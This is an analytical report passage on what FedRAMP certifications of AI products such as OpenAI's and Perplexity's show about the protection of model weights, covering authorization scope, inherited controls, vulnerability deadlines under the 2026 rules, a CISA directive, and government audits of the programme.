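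The name "ChatGPT Enterprise" in FedRAMP's Marketplace is misleading, because a company that buys ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise gets a different version from the certified one. OpenAI's *Product compliance status*, a table from July 2026, shows FedRAMP coverage only for two government versions, ChatGPT FedRAMP and OpenAI API FedRAMP. Ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise and the ordinary API have commercial audits instead. According to OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, government API customers must send their requests to a designated government address, and OpenAI operates the government versions with additional access restrictions.

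OpenAI doesn't mention model weights in the announcement, the table or the help article. Agencies can check the scope document and the account of shared responsibilities, which OpenAI offers them through its Trust Portal. The rule requires the servers that answer agency queries to be in scope, but the public material doesn't show where else OpenAI keeps the same weights or whether an assessor examined those places.

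Copies of the weights probably also exist outside the certified product, because the government API offers all of the flagship GPT models from the commercial API. The models also change. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available through the authorized service in August 2026. An assessment from before April could not have examined how OpenAI protected those weights.

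Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, received the first Class C certification under the full 2026 rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). Its assessor, 360 Advanced, said it had examined the Key Security Indicators within the assessment scope, the automated checks behind them and the machine-readable evidence, according to *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (EconoTimes, 2026). FedRAMP's listing, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, dates the current status to 28 October 2026 and the first certification to 1 February. The listing showed the product at Class B in between, so a "certified since" date can be older than the present class.

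A certified AI product may not contain the weights of the models it offers. CIOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* lists GPT, Claude and Gemini alongside Perplexity's Sonar in a government bundle. If Perplexity sends a query to another company's model over a network connection, the weights stay with that company or its cloud host. The certificate would then be evidence of how Perplexity handles the query, but it would provide almost no evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google protects the model.

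FedRAMP lists Anthropic's own 20x entry as not yet certified, with no authorizations and an unknown class. The Marketplace includes services that are still preparing for assessment, so a listing alone does not show that a service is certified.

Anthropic already sells to agencies by other means. In its public-sector FAQ, Anthropic describes Claude for Government as authorized at High, and also offers Claude through government versions of Amazon's and Google's clouds. It says Claude Enterprise isn't FedRAMP authorized, even when bought through Amazon's online marketplace. A customer who wants to check the High claim should ask which certified service contains Claude for Government, because a product can be part of another company's certification. EconoTimes reported one such case in October 2026, in which the FedRAMP Marketplace listed a product called OnePlan within the boundary of a Class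 D service run by Project Hosts.

Anthropic's FAQ says that FedRAMP does not authorize the models themselves, because "AI models are software components, not cloud services." The authorization belongs to the cloud that runs them. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reported that Amazon's GovCloud was approved in June 2025 to host selected Claude and Llama models for High workloads. Meta lets people download Llama's weights, so they needed little protection from theft, but the approval still made sense because its purpose was to protect the data that agencies send to the models. Claude's weights are secret, but the approval alone is no evidence that anyone applied a stricter test to them than to Llama's.

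A cloud company's FedRAMP authorization doesn't necessarily cover every service the company sells. Microsoft (2025) lists the individual services in its audit scope. A developer planning to keep model weights on an authorized cloud should check whether the specific storage, computing and key-management services it will use are covered.

FedRAMP's prioritization of AI services also focuses on customer data. To qualify for priority in 2025, a provider had to offer suitable login and administrative features, show demand from agencies, sell through a government purchasing schedule and be able to complete a 20x authorization within two months. FedRAMP (2025) also required providers to guarantee that model information from training on customer data would not leave the customer's environment without permission. None of the criteria concerned protecting the provider's own weights.

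### Inherited, shared and provider-only controls

A chat service that rents its machines from a certified cloud doesn't have to build its own data centre or prove that the cloud's guards check badges. It can inherit those controls, meaning that it relies on safeguards the cloud already operates and an assessor has already examined. Each control then falls into one of three groups:

- For a fully inherited control, the cloud does all the work.
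- For a shared control, the cloud provides part of the safeguard and the chat provider has to configure or complete it.
- For a provider-only control, the chat provider does all the work.

NIST calls these common, hybrid and system-specific controls. The division depends on the design of the service, so one company can fully inherit a control for which another shares responsibility.

The cloud company writes a customer responsibility matrix that lists, for each control, its own part and the part left to its customers. The chat provider must carry out its part and show this in its own package. It also needs a similar document for the agencies that use the chat service, which have their own duties, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. A single safeguard can therefore depend on three organizations and two documents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes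 for Congress, has found gaps in such documents.

Inheritance also affects scope. Under the April 2025 draft, if a service used another certified service, only the way it configured and used that service would be in scope. If it used an uncertified service, every part of that service that handled federal information, or was likely to affect that information, would be in scope. This would give providers a strong incentive to build on a certified cloud, as FedRAMP intended.

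### Three controls for one chat service

Suppose a developer runs a government chat service on a certified cloud. It keeps the weights in the cloud's file storage, and rented servers load them to answer queries. Inheritance can work differently for physical access, encryption and least privilege.

| Control | The cloud's part | The developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access (PE-03) | Guards, locks and visitor checks at the data centre | Usually only its own offices and equipment |
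| Encryption at rest (SC-28) | Encryption tools and key storage | Turning encryption on and deciding who can use the keys |
| Least privilege (AC-06) | The permission system, and limits on the cloud's own staff | Deciding what each employee and program can do |

Physical access controls are almost entirely inherited from the cloud provider. The cloud provider's assessor examines the locks, interviews the guards and checks the visitor records. The developer's assessor confirms, without visiting the data centres, that the developer uses locations and services covered by the cloud's certificate. It also checks anything left on the developer's side, such as an office where administrators keep their hardware keys. This division of work is sensible because it would be impractical for a large cloud company to let the assessor of every service it hosts inspect its data centres.

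Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. The 2021 boundary guidance links it to two controls, SC-28 for stored data and SC-13 for using encryption software that has passed government validation. The cloud provider supplies the tools, but the developer must turn on encryption for each store, decide whether the provider or the developer manages the keys, and limit who can ask the key service to unlock a file.

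A developer can leave the weights exposed even when the cloud's encryption works correctly. The SC-28 control has a blank for the information it protects, and a developer might enter only agency data, so the weights would not be encrypted under this control. The developer might also encrypt the weights but let every administrator use the key. Encryption at rest would still protect the weights well if someone stole a disk, but an intruder using an administrator's account could read them, because the cloud automatically decrypts files when that account opens them.

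Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need. The developer inherits the cloud provider's permission system and its restrictions on its own employees, but must decide who on its side gets which permissions. Suppose the developer has 40 administrators, three of whom maintain the model storage. With the same cloud and the same responsibility matrix, it could carefully limit access to the weights to those three, perhaps only with a colleague's approval, or carelessly give all 40 the same powerful role.

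This third control probably matters most for the theft of weights over a network, and the cloud's certificate helps least with it. An assessor would have to look at the developer's actual permissions, including those of automated programs, but may concentrate on who can read agency data because FedRAMP exists to protect that data. Someone relying on the assessment for weights should ask for the list of people and programs that can read the model files, and for proof that the assessor checked it.

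### What inheritance does to the evidence

Inheriting safeguards has advantages, because a major cloud company can afford better guards, specialist hardware and a larger security team than most of its customers. One thorough examination of its data centres is also more useful than hundreds of hurried ones. For physical security, a developer on a certified cloud is probably safer than the same developer would be with its own servers in a rented room.

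The chat service's package, however, contains little direct evidence about the underlying cloud. In the January 2025 draft, FedRAMP told assessors not to repeat the relevant inherited controls, just as penetration testers may leave out an underlying authorized cloud. FedRAMP said agencies should review the cloud's package separately. In its example, the chat provider need not explain how the cloud wipes disks for disposal, but an agency needs to read the cloud's account before moving data there. A private customer may be unable to get either package, and would then have only the two certificates as evidence.

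The two assessments can also differ in date and class. For example, a Moderate (Class C) chat service can run on a High (Class D) cloud. The service benefits from the cloud's stronger safeguards, but its own permissions and code have only had a Class C assessment.

Gaps can appear where the two sets of responsibilities meet. Suppose the cloud company can record every use of an encryption key, but only after a customer turns the feature on, and the matrix lists these records as a shared control. The developer assumes the cloud company is keeping the records, and the cloud company assumes the developer has turned the feature on. If someone decrypts the weights, no record exists. Each company can show an assessor a document that gives the other some responsibility, so the assessor has to ask for an actual record of a key being used.

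Even when both sides do their jobs, the services on one cloud share its hidden flaws. If 20 certified services run on a cloud that has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in its storage permissions, there is a 5% chance that all 20 are exposed together. If each service instead had its own separate infrastructure with the same 5% risk, the average number exposed would be the same, one in 20, but a flaw in all 20 at once would be extraordinarily unlikely.

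Although these figures are invented, services do depend on their cloud's safeguards, so several certificates together can give less assurance than their number suggests. Twenty certificates for services on one cloud represent 20 examinations of the services but only one of the cloud. If a developer keeps copies of its weights with three certified hosts that all rent from the same cloud, the hosts' defences are not fully independent. A single flaw in the cloud could expose every copy, and a thief also has three applications to attack instead of one.

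### Developers with their own data centres

The 20x route depends more on inheritance than Rev5 does. It still accepts only services that run on already certified infrastructure, so a new 20x certificate relies on a Rev5 assessment of the building and the physical machines.

FedRAMP has proposed names for three hosting arrangements. A cloud-hosted service runs mainly on other companies' cloud services, and its provider isn't responsible for the physical infrastructure. A self-hosted service runs mainly on physical infrastructure that its provider is responsible for, even if the machines are in a rented building or a contractor manages them. A hybrid-hosted service uses some of each. The planned Class D pilot is for cloud-hosted services.

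FedRAMP left self-hosted services until last because few providers run their own infrastructure. It plans to admit them and hybrid-hosted services under its 2027 rules, and has scheduled a draft for February. It hopes to reuse certifications that data-centre operators already hold instead of designing new tests for everything. Someone evaluating weight security would then have to find out what those certifications test.

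Even under the present limit, a developer could train a model in its own data centre and copy it to a certified cloud to serve agencies under a 20x certificate. The assessment would cover the cloud servers that run the copy, but the original could stay in a data centre that no FedRAMP assessor has visited.

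## What happens to known weaknesses and later changes?

A certificate describes a service as it was when the assessor examined it. Some of the assessor's findings may still be unresolved on the day of approval. After the assessment, engineers also replace machines and add features, and researchers publish new flaws in the underlying software. FedRAMP therefore requires providers to keep a record of their weaknesses and report on the service for as long as it stays certified.

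FedRAMP's rules limit how long a provider that stores model weights can leave a known flaw open before acting. Under the routine that most services followed until late 2026, a provider could leave a serious flaw open for 60 days without breaking a rule. The 2026 vulnerability rules shorten that period for the worst flaws, but they define those by the harm to federal agencies.

### Approval with open weaknesses

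A provider doesn't have to fix every weakness before approval. On the agency path, the assessor and the provider brief the sponsoring agency on the test results. FedRAMP tells the provider to bring a plan and timeline for the remaining risks, and a list of any exceptions that need the authorizing official's approval. The official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risks.

Under the older rules, the remaining weaknesses go into the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a spreadsheet with one row for each weakness. Suppose the assessor found the emergency account from the earlier example, which accepted a password alone, and the provider couldn't fix it before approval. The main fields might read as follows:

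| Field | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that stays the same until the provider closes the entry |
| Control | IA-02(01), multi-factor login for administrators |
| Weakness | Emergency account accepts a password alone |
| Source | The assessor's login test |
| Affected assets | All production servers |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Resources needed | Two hardware keys and two days of an engineer's time |
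| Plan | Require a key for the account and store the keys in a safe |
| Date detected | 3 March |
| Date due | 2 April |
| Milestones | Keys arrive by 12 March; engineer tests the new login by 26 March |
| Changes to milestones | Keys delayed until 19 March |
| Risk rating | High |
| Exception or supplier dependency | None |
| Evidence | To follow: a record of the account refusing a password alone |

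The provider leaves the original due date in place and records delays in the field for changed milestones, so a reader can see how often it has postponed a repair. Many old entries with repeated delays suggest that the provider can't keep up. A very short list is harder to interpret, because it may come from a careful provider or from one that doesn't look very hard for weaknesses.

FedRAMP's Rev5 baseline gave providers 30 days from discovery to deal with a High-risk flaw, 90 days for a Moderate one and 180 days for a Low one. These ratings apply to individual flaws, not the whole service, so a Moderate (Class C) service can have High-risk flaws. According to *FedRAMP 20x VDR VER Compliance Deadline*, by the compliance software company RegScale, customers' programmes were still built around the 30-day limit in 2026.

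A provider can also ask for more time, or for permission to leave a weakness alone, on four recognised grounds:

- **False positive.** The scanner reported a flaw that isn't there, perhaps because it read an old version number on software that the supplier had already repaired.
- **Lowered risk.** The flaw is real, but something about the service makes it harder to exploit or less damaging. Lowering a rating from High to Moderate adds 60 days to the deadline.
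- **Operational need.** The repair would break something the service depends on. The weakness can then stay open indefinitely behind other safeguards, although FedRAMP did not accept this reason for a flaw still rated High.
- **Waiting for a supplier.** Only the maker of the software can repair it and hasn't done so yet. The provider has to check with the supplier at least once a month.

The authorizing official has to approve the first three. All four are sensible, since no large service could run without them, but the case for lowering a risk rating often depends on who the attacker is. For example, a provider may argue that a flaw matters little because only machines inside its network can reach it. That argument is good when the attacker is a criminal scanning the internet for easy targets, but much weaker when a state attacker has already taken over an employee's laptop.

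### Monitoring a Rev5 service

After approval, a Rev5 provider has to keep its agency customers informed. *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*, a March 2026 FedRAMP proposal, restates the traditional duties. The provider shares its monthly scans and an updated POA&M with FedRAMP and every agency customer, invites them all to a monthly meeting, and passes on the assessor's annual scans.

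The assessor also returns every year, tests a core set of controls, and rotates through the others so that each is tested at least once every three years. AC-04, the control on where information may travel, is not in the core set. If an engineer loosened those restrictions shortly after a test and the provider's own checks missed the change, a path for copying out a model could stay open for almost three years before an assessor examined it.

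For a larger change, the provider had to describe the plan and its likely effect on security, then wait for the authorizing official to approve it. The 2026 rules rely mainly on notice rather than approval. FedRAMP (2026) describes them as letting providers change their own products "while keeping agency customers in the loop". FedRAMP can still make a provider delay changes or seek approval in advance, but only as a condition of a corrective action plan or another agreement.

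Not having to wait for a signature should let providers replace weak components sooner, but it also means a service can change a good deal between assessments. An AI developer might add a new model, with its own weights and storage, months before an assessor returns. If the developer merely copies the weights to storage outside the assessment scope, agencies may never hear of it.

### From warning to revocation

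The March 2026 proposal also contained a ladder of penalties for Rev5 providers that stopped sharing their monthly information or holding their meetings. It would have counted failures until the provider went 12 months without one:

1. After one failure, FedRAMP asks for a corrective action plan, tells all agencies and allows a month to carry out the plan.
2. After two, FedRAMP asks for an updated plan and tells the agencies again.
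3. After three, FedRAMP also marks the service as in remediation on its public Marketplace and summarises the failures there.
4. After four, FedRAMP warns the agencies that it is about to revoke the certification.
5. After five, FedRAMP revokes the certification and removes the service from the Marketplace for at least six months. The provider then needs a full new assessment to return.

So a provider could have withheld its scans in four separate months and kept its certification. In June FedRAMP decided to move nearly all such requirements from the guidance for individual controls to its general rules, which are stricter. Under FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, a service that misses the date for adopting a set of rules must take corrective action during a grace period, and it loses its certification if it still isn't following the rules when that period ends.

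Since July 2026 the Marketplace has shown whether a service is in remediation or under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP has added a log of each certification's history. Both are public, so a private customer who can't see a provider's POA&M can at least check them.

### Sixty days without breaking a rule

Under the monthly routine, a serious flaw can remain unrepaired for 60 days. Suppose a provider scans its servers on 1 March, and a serious flaw appears the next day, perhaps because an engineer installs a faulty package. The next scan finds the flaw on 1 April. The provider rates it High and repairs it 30 days later, on 1 May.

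A High-risk flaw that appears just after a monthly scan can stay open for 60 days even if the provider meets every deadline. The longest permitted exposure is the interval between scans plus the time allowed for the repair, which is 120 days for a Moderate flaw and 210 for a Low one. If flaws appear at random during the month, a High-risk flaw waits 15 days on average for the next scan, and a provider that uses all the allowed repair time leaves it open for about 45 days.

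Flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting were an exception, because CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, sets separate due dates for them. Many providers scan daily and repair serious flaws within hours, but the certificate only shows that a provider had to meet the deadlines, so a customer relying on it alone should assume the full 60 days. In June 2026, FedRAMP itself called the monthly scanning process that most Rev5 services followed "insufficient".

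### The 2026 vulnerability rules

Providers could adopt the new rules from 4 July 2026. The rules become mandatory on both routes on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) has the provider make three judgements about a flaw in place of the single risk rating. The provider decides whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the flaw and whether someone on the internet can reach it, even indirectly. It then rates the potential effect on federal agencies from N1 to N5. An N5 flaw could have a "debilitating" effect on more than one agency, for example by exposing most of their data. An N4 flaw could have a debilitating effect on one agency or seriously disrupt several. N3 means serious disruption to one agency, N2 a narrow effect and N1 a minimal one.

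How often a provider should scan now depends on its class. FedRAMP expects a Class C provider to check everything whose configuration is likely to drift from what the provider intended at least every 14 days, and a Class D provider to do so at least every seven. Machines that are unlikely to drift need a check every month, and providers should also check samples of similar machines every three days at Class C and daily at Class D. After finding a flaw, a Class C provider has five days to evaluate it and a Class D provider has two. The time allowed for reducing the danger starts when the evaluation ends.

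In most cases, the flaw from the March example would now last less time. The table adds up the interval between checks, the time to evaluate the flaw and the time to first reduce the danger, again assuming the flaw appears just after a check.

| Flaw | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk flaw under the old rules | 60 days | 60 days |
| N5, exploitable from the internet | 14 + 5 + 2 = 21 days | 7 + 2 + 0.5 = 9.5 days |
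| N4, exploitable from the internet | 14 + 5 + 4 = 23 days | 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 days |
| N3, exploitable from the internet | 14 + 5 + 16 = 35 days | 7 + 2 + 8 = 17 days |
| N4, but unlikely to be exploitable | 14 + 5 + 64 = 83 days | 7 + 2 + 32 = 41 days |

For the most dangerous flaws, the new limits cut exposure by about two thirds at Class C and by more than four fifths at Class D. If the provider considers the affected machine unlikely to drift, the monthly interval applies and the N5 figures rise to 37 and about 33 days.

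The time limit for dealing with a flaw now depends heavily on the provider's judgement. At Class C, an N4 flaw on an internet-facing server has a limit of 23 days if the provider thinks an attacker could exploit it and 83 days if it doesn't. The old limit was 60 days. FedRAMP believes most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable in practice, and it is probably right. It also warns that a provider which makes these judgements recklessly risks its certification, but it would usually learn of a bad judgement only after someone had exploited the flaw.

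A provider can also meet the time limits in the table by lowering a flaw's rating without fully repairing it. For example, it can meet the two-day limit for an N5 flaw by blocking one route to it, so that the flaw becomes an N4, and then use the limits for N4, N3 and N2 in turn. At Class C, an internet-facing flaw could remain in some form for 48 days after evaluation if all the limits run from the same date, or for 70 days if each reduction starts a new period. Quick partial measures are still valuable because they can block attacks before a full repair is ready.

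The rules also say only that providers "should" meet these limits, although FedRAMP's June notice calls them "maximum timeframes". Providers must, however, evaluate and track each flaw, and report any that are overdue with an explanation. If a provider has neither repaired nor fully contained a flaw after 192 days, it must label the flaw an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why it accepted it, but it doesn't have to give a date for repairing it.

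How often a provider must check that its safeguards are still in place depends more on its authorization route than on its class. A 20x provider at Class C must verify and validate its machines every three days, while a Rev5 provider must do so only once a month, even at Class D, which is the higher class.

### Reports in place of the POA&M

Providers that follow the new rules no longer keep a POA&M for FedRAMP, though agencies may still keep their own. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the POA&M's retirement among the main changes for Rev5 services. FedRAMP's *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process* advises providers to tell their agencies before switching and not to email FedRAMP about it.

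Instead of the spreadsheet, the provider sends a report at least monthly. For each flaw, the report gives the time and source of the detection, the three judgements, each reduction in the rating so far, and when the next is expected. This history is more informative than a single due date. But the provider no longer has to report some of what the POA&M contained, including the affected machines, the person responsible and the resources needed. The list of machines is particularly important for protecting weights, because without it a reader can't tell whether an open flaw is on a server that holds a model.

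FedRAMP also recommends that agencies normally look only at overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2. This spares agencies that read the reports thousands of trivial entries, but a flaw with a low rating may get no outside attention. Coalfire, an assessment firm, reports in *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* that critics worry companies will rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much safer. FedRAMP argued in June that a fixed minimum tends to become everyone's target, and the new limits could become targets too.

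FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) replaces the monthly meeting with a quarterly cycle. Every three months, a provider must send out a report on changes to the service, planned changes, accepted vulnerabilities and security incidents. If no reportable incident occurred, the provider must state that. It then reviews the report with agencies in a meeting, where it chooses the topics it considers most relevant. These rules take effect at different times for the two routes.

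| Rules | Route | New services | Existing services | Grace period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Both | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Collaborative monitoring | Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 2 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Collaborative monitoring | 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First independent assessment begun after 1 January 2027 |

Services certified in the 20x pilot, including OpenAI's, must use their quarterly meetings to show progress towards the full rules. FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) moved their annual assessment dates to 7 March 2027.

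A provider may share the quarterly report with other customers, or publish it, if it judges that this won't harm the service. An AI developer choosing a host can therefore ask for the report, and FedRAMP's rules don't require the provider to refuse all such requests.

### A flaw that exposes only the weights

The new ratings measure harm to agencies, so a flaw that would let someone steal a model can get a very low priority. Suppose a permissions mistake gives an outsider read access to the storage system that holds a commercial model's weights, but to nothing else. The outsider can't alter the files or see any agency's prompts, so the provider could reasonably rate the flaw N1 under FedRAMP's definitions.

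The table of deadlines starts at N2. The provider should act on flaws rated lower than that "during routine operations as determined necessary by the provider". Such a flaw would have no deadline until day 192, when the provider would have to label it as accepted.

Many flaws cause both kinds of harm. A flaw that gives an intruder control of the servers answering agency queries exposes the prompts along with the weights, and would deserve a high rating. FedRAMP also tells providers to assume the worst when they don't know how a flaw would affect customers. And a developer whose most valuable asset can be read by strangers has a strong reason to fix the problem the same day, whatever FedRAMP requires. The low rating matters most when the provider hosts someone else's weights, since its staff may just fix flaws in order of their FedRAMP ratings.

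The number of agency customers affects the rating too. N5 requires a debilitating effect on more than one agency, so a flaw in a service with only one agency customer can't be rated above N4, however bad it is. At Class C, the time allowed for an internet-facing flaw is four days at N4, compared with two at N5. A developer renting space from a certified host can address both problems by contractually requiring the host to treat any flaw that exposes the weights as N5.

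### The CISA directive and the surge in recorded flaws

FedRAMP had planned to make the vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It brought the rules forward because CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone fixing lower-risk ones.

According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, the directive sorts flaws by whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether it would give the attacker control of the system. An agency has three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four conditions, and two weeks or two months for less dangerous flaws.

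*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the directive binds civilian agencies but not their contractors. However, CISA told agencies to review their contracts with this in mind. Agencies must begin meeting the new limits on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP chose the same date for cloud providers so that agencies could rely on them.

FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that a provider following FedRAMP's rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations. A Class C provider has five days to evaluate an N5 flaw and two more to reduce it, which is longer than the directive's three-day limit, but that limit applies only to flaws in CISA's catalogue. Under a separate FedRAMP rule, providers should repair those flaws by CISA's due dates. That rule is also a "should", which FedRAMP reads as allowing exceptions for valid technical reasons.

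According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA connected the directive with AI, which is helping people find more flaws and leaving defenders less time to fix them. Clubic reported in November, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had already passed 100,000. Krebs on Security reported in October, in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year.

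At that rate, a little over 300 flaws are recorded worldwide each day, or almost 19,000 in the 60 days of the March example. Clubic cites an estimate by the security firm VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be roughly 260 of those 19,000. The same calculation gives about 90 exploited flaws in the 21 days that the new rules allow for an N5 flaw at Class C. Any one provider uses only a small part of the affected software, so its numbers would be far lower, but the proportions would be the same.

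These figures support sorting flaws by danger. A provider that treated every finding as equally urgent would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody exploits, and might fix the dangerous ones late. The figures are less reassuring about state attackers, because VulnCheck can count only the exploitation that somebody has noticed. There is also no deadline for fixing a flaw that its discoverer has kept secret.

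### When FedRAMP tested its own alarm

Deadlines in hours or days are useful only if a warning reaches someone who can act on it. In September 2025, CISA issued an emergency directive about Cisco devices that attackers might have compromised, and FedRAMP wrote to cloud providers about it. FedRAMP (2026) later reported that its messages had "systematically failed to reach" providers because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. These providers had been certified as having a working process for responding to incidents.

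FedRAMP responded by requiring every provider to maintain a security inbox, with effect from 5 January 2026, and by testing the inboxes every quarter. In the first test, on 9 March, it wrote to all 635 listed services. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) gives the results:

| Services | Share that answered | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|
| High (Class D) | 88% | 88% |
| Moderate (Class C) | 77% | 91% |
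| Low (Class B) | 80% | 98% |
| All | 80% | 93% of those that answered |

In a test of the inbox, about 127 services didn't answer an emergency message, including roughly one in eight of those certified for the government's most sensitive unclassified work. FedRAMP's conclusion that the inbox was "working as intended" is generous given that result.

The third test, in July, went much better. By then the grace period had ended, and a provider that did not respond could lose its certification. FedRAMP received answers from 652 services, or 99%. The other ten, seven Class C and three Class B, did not answer any of five emails, and FedRAMP could not reach them through their agency customers either. FedRAMP named them publicly and gave them until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certification the next day. Some other providers answered late, and FedRAMP told agencies about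 them but did not publish their names or number.

The improvement shows that providers respond when FedRAMP attaches a penalty to a simple, measurable duty. But FedRAMP has to announce each test at least ten business days in advance, and in July it gave every provider a week to fill in a form. In a real emergency, a Class D provider has 12 hours by default to say when it expects to resolve the problem, and a Class C provider has until the second business day. A good result in July is evidence that a provider reads its inbox, but it is little evidence of how quickly the provider could find and repair a compromised device.

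When FedRAMP revised its incident rules in June 2026, it wrote that most providers "were not properly following" the long-standing procedures for reporting incidents to the government. If so, a clean incident history in an older package may only mean that the provider didn't report its incidents.

The July form also asked each provider to confirm that it would adopt the vulnerability rules by 7 December. In November FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would use its next inbox test to ask about each service's progress in adopting them. Providers will report this progress themselves, and for most Rev5 services an assessor will not check their answers until the next annual assessment.

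## What did GAO and inspectors general find?

Most of FedRAMP's information about a service comes from the provider or from an assessor that the provider pays. Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) and inspectors general, who are independent auditors inside agencies, have examined how well this works. In reviews published between 2019 and 2026, they repeatedly found that agencies had not read what providers sent them, or could not show that they had. They rarely examined the quality of the assessments, so they found out much less about it.

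### The FedRAMP office's goals

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, came closest to auditing the assessors. GSA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) began as a review of how FedRAMP accredited assessment firms. During preliminary work, the auditors concluded that there were risks in the FedRAMP office itself. They then examined whether the office's goals were good enough to show if it was doing its job, by reading policies and interviewing officials.

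The auditors found that the office's mission statement was a long list of directives. The office had four goals and eight objectives, and some objectives were too vague to measure, such as "Promote better understanding". Two of the objectives were to add more cloud services, and another was to finish every authorization within six months. The goal "Maintain internal quality controls" had no objective. An official told the auditors that the office was under outside pressure to work faster while maintaining its standards.

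The office had set targets for volume and speed but none for quality, so it would have had trouble telling whether faster approvals were making its reviews worse. The lack of a quality target doesn't show that the office reviewed packages badly, since staff can do careful work without a written one.

GSA agreed with all three recommendations, which were to rewrite the mission, make the objectives measurable and align the two. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2023) confirmed that GSA had made these changes. The review covered only those changes, not the original question about assessors.

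### Ten agency systems in 2019

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) covers whether agencies used FedRAMP, whether they followed its process, and what participants thought of it. The auditors surveyed 24 large agencies and 83 providers, 47 of which replied. They also examined the documents for ten systems at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), GSA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). All ten ran on authorized cloud services that were among the most widely used in government.

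The number of FedRAMP authorizations held by the 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. But 15 of the agencies also reported using a total of 247 services that FedRAMP had not authorized, although OMB had required agencies to use the programme since June 2014. An agency's name on a provider's customer list therefore did not prove that FedRAMP had authorized the service.

The documents GAO found incomplete were the agencies' own, which are separate from the provider's package. An agency that builds a system on an authorized cloud has to write a security plan for its share of the controls, test those controls and keep its own POA&M. The table shows how many systems were missing all or part of each item.

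| Agency's document | Missing or incomplete item | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of responsibilities | None | 0 of 10 |
| Security plan | How the agency had put its controls in place | 9 of 10 |
| Security plan | Proof that an official had approved the current version | 5 of 10 |
| Security plan | Description of the authorization boundary | 4 of 10 |
| Assessment report | Results for every control the auditors checked | 7 of 10 |
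| POA&M | Cost of the repair and source of the money | 8 of 9 |
| POA&M | Changes to milestones and dates | 4 of 9 |
| Authorization letter for the cloud service | The letter itself | 5 of 10 |

The tenth system had no open weaknesses in its POA&M, so the auditors had no entries to check.

The missing test results matter more than the missing funding sources. Leaving a funding source out of a POA&M does not make a weakness more dangerous, and all nine POA&Ms gave a completion date. The auditors checked up to 24 important controls for each system. The report for one of GSA's own systems gave no summary of results for 17 of them, so anyone relying on that report would not have known whether those controls worked.

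Agencies had sent FedRAMP a letter for only three of the ten systems. FedRAMP uses these letters to learn which agencies use a service, so without them it may be slow to warn an agency that a provider has been attacked or has lost its authorization.

GSA and HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations to them, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of HHS, objected that GAO had focused too narrowly on documents. USAID produced more records, which led GAO to withdraw one recommendation. EPA disputed most of GAO's findings about it. For example, it argued that its assessor had fully documented the test results for one system. GAO replied that nothing EPA provided summarized how the agency had tested the repair of a critical control that had previously failed. GAO had the better argument on that point, because an untested repair may not have worked.

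OMB neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation that it hold agencies to its policy, and said it had no means of enforcing the policy. It also objected that the surveys measured perceptions rather than whether FedRAMP was meeting its objectives. This is a fair criticism of the survey results on security, in which eleven agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten said it had made no difference and one said its data had become less secure.

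The same caution applies to agencies' praise for assessors. Of 23 agencies, 22 found the independent assessments at least slightly beneficial, including ten that found them very beneficial. Officials said the assessments made their own reviews easier and avoided duplication. But an agency that uses an assessor's report to save itself work is unlikely to discover what the assessor missed. Some officials also said that the quality of packages varied and that some required extra work from them.

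Agencies were less satisfied with continuous monitoring after approval, and 21 of 23 wanted it improved. Providers' reports came as copy-protected files that agencies could not easily load into their own security tools. FedRAMP's portal could notify an agency when a provider posted its monthly update, but agencies didn't know about this feature. Of the 47 providers that replied, 36 also reported difficulties with monitoring.

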